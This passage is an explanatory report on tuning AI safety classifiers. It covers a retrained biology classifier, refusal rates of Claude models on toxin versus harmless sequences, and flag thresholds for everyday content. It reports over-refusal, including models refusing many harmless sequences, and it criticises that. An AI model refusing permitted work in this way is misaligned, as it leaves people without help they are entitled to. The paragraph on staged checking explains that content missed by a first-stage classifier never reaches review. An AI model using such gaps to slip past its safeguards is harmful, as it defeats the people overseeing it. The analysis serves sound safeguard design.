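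Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the update still bars dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The old rules had been too broad, so relabelling under them would probably not have achieved the same reduction. Anthropic said it checked that the new classifier still caught harmful content, but the 85% figure doesn't measure that.

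A better layer can sometimes reduce false refusals with little loss of safety. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the harmless ones. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. However, a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a toxin.

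Checking requests in stages can undermine the any-flag rule. In biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. This saves computing power, but content that the first stage misses never reaches the second. An item is therefore flagged only if both stages flag it, so the first stage has to miss very little.

### Everyday content

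With rude posts, dark humour or profanity, a miss does less damage and false refusals affect many more people. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe. With the full policy, their best model, Gemini 3.5, would catch about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 15 harmless ones. At that rate there are 36 harmless posts for each unsafe one, so blocking on any flag makes sense only if missing an unsafe post is about 39 times as bad as removing a harmless one, which few people would say about a rude post.

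Requiring two flags, or using one well-tested guard with a quick appeal, would usually be better here. Consistency also matters more, because users see many of these decisions and compare them. The developer can improve consistency by making the rules more detailed. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, this roughly halved how often models flagged random posts and brought some models closer to human judgements. Separate labels are still useful for testing, even if every guard is trained on the same labels.

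Most products face both kinds of harm, so the number of flags needed to block a request should depend on its category. But if a classifier mislabels a question about a toxin as everyday health advice, one layer's correct warning may no longer be enough to block it. When the category is uncertain, the developer should apply the stricter rule.
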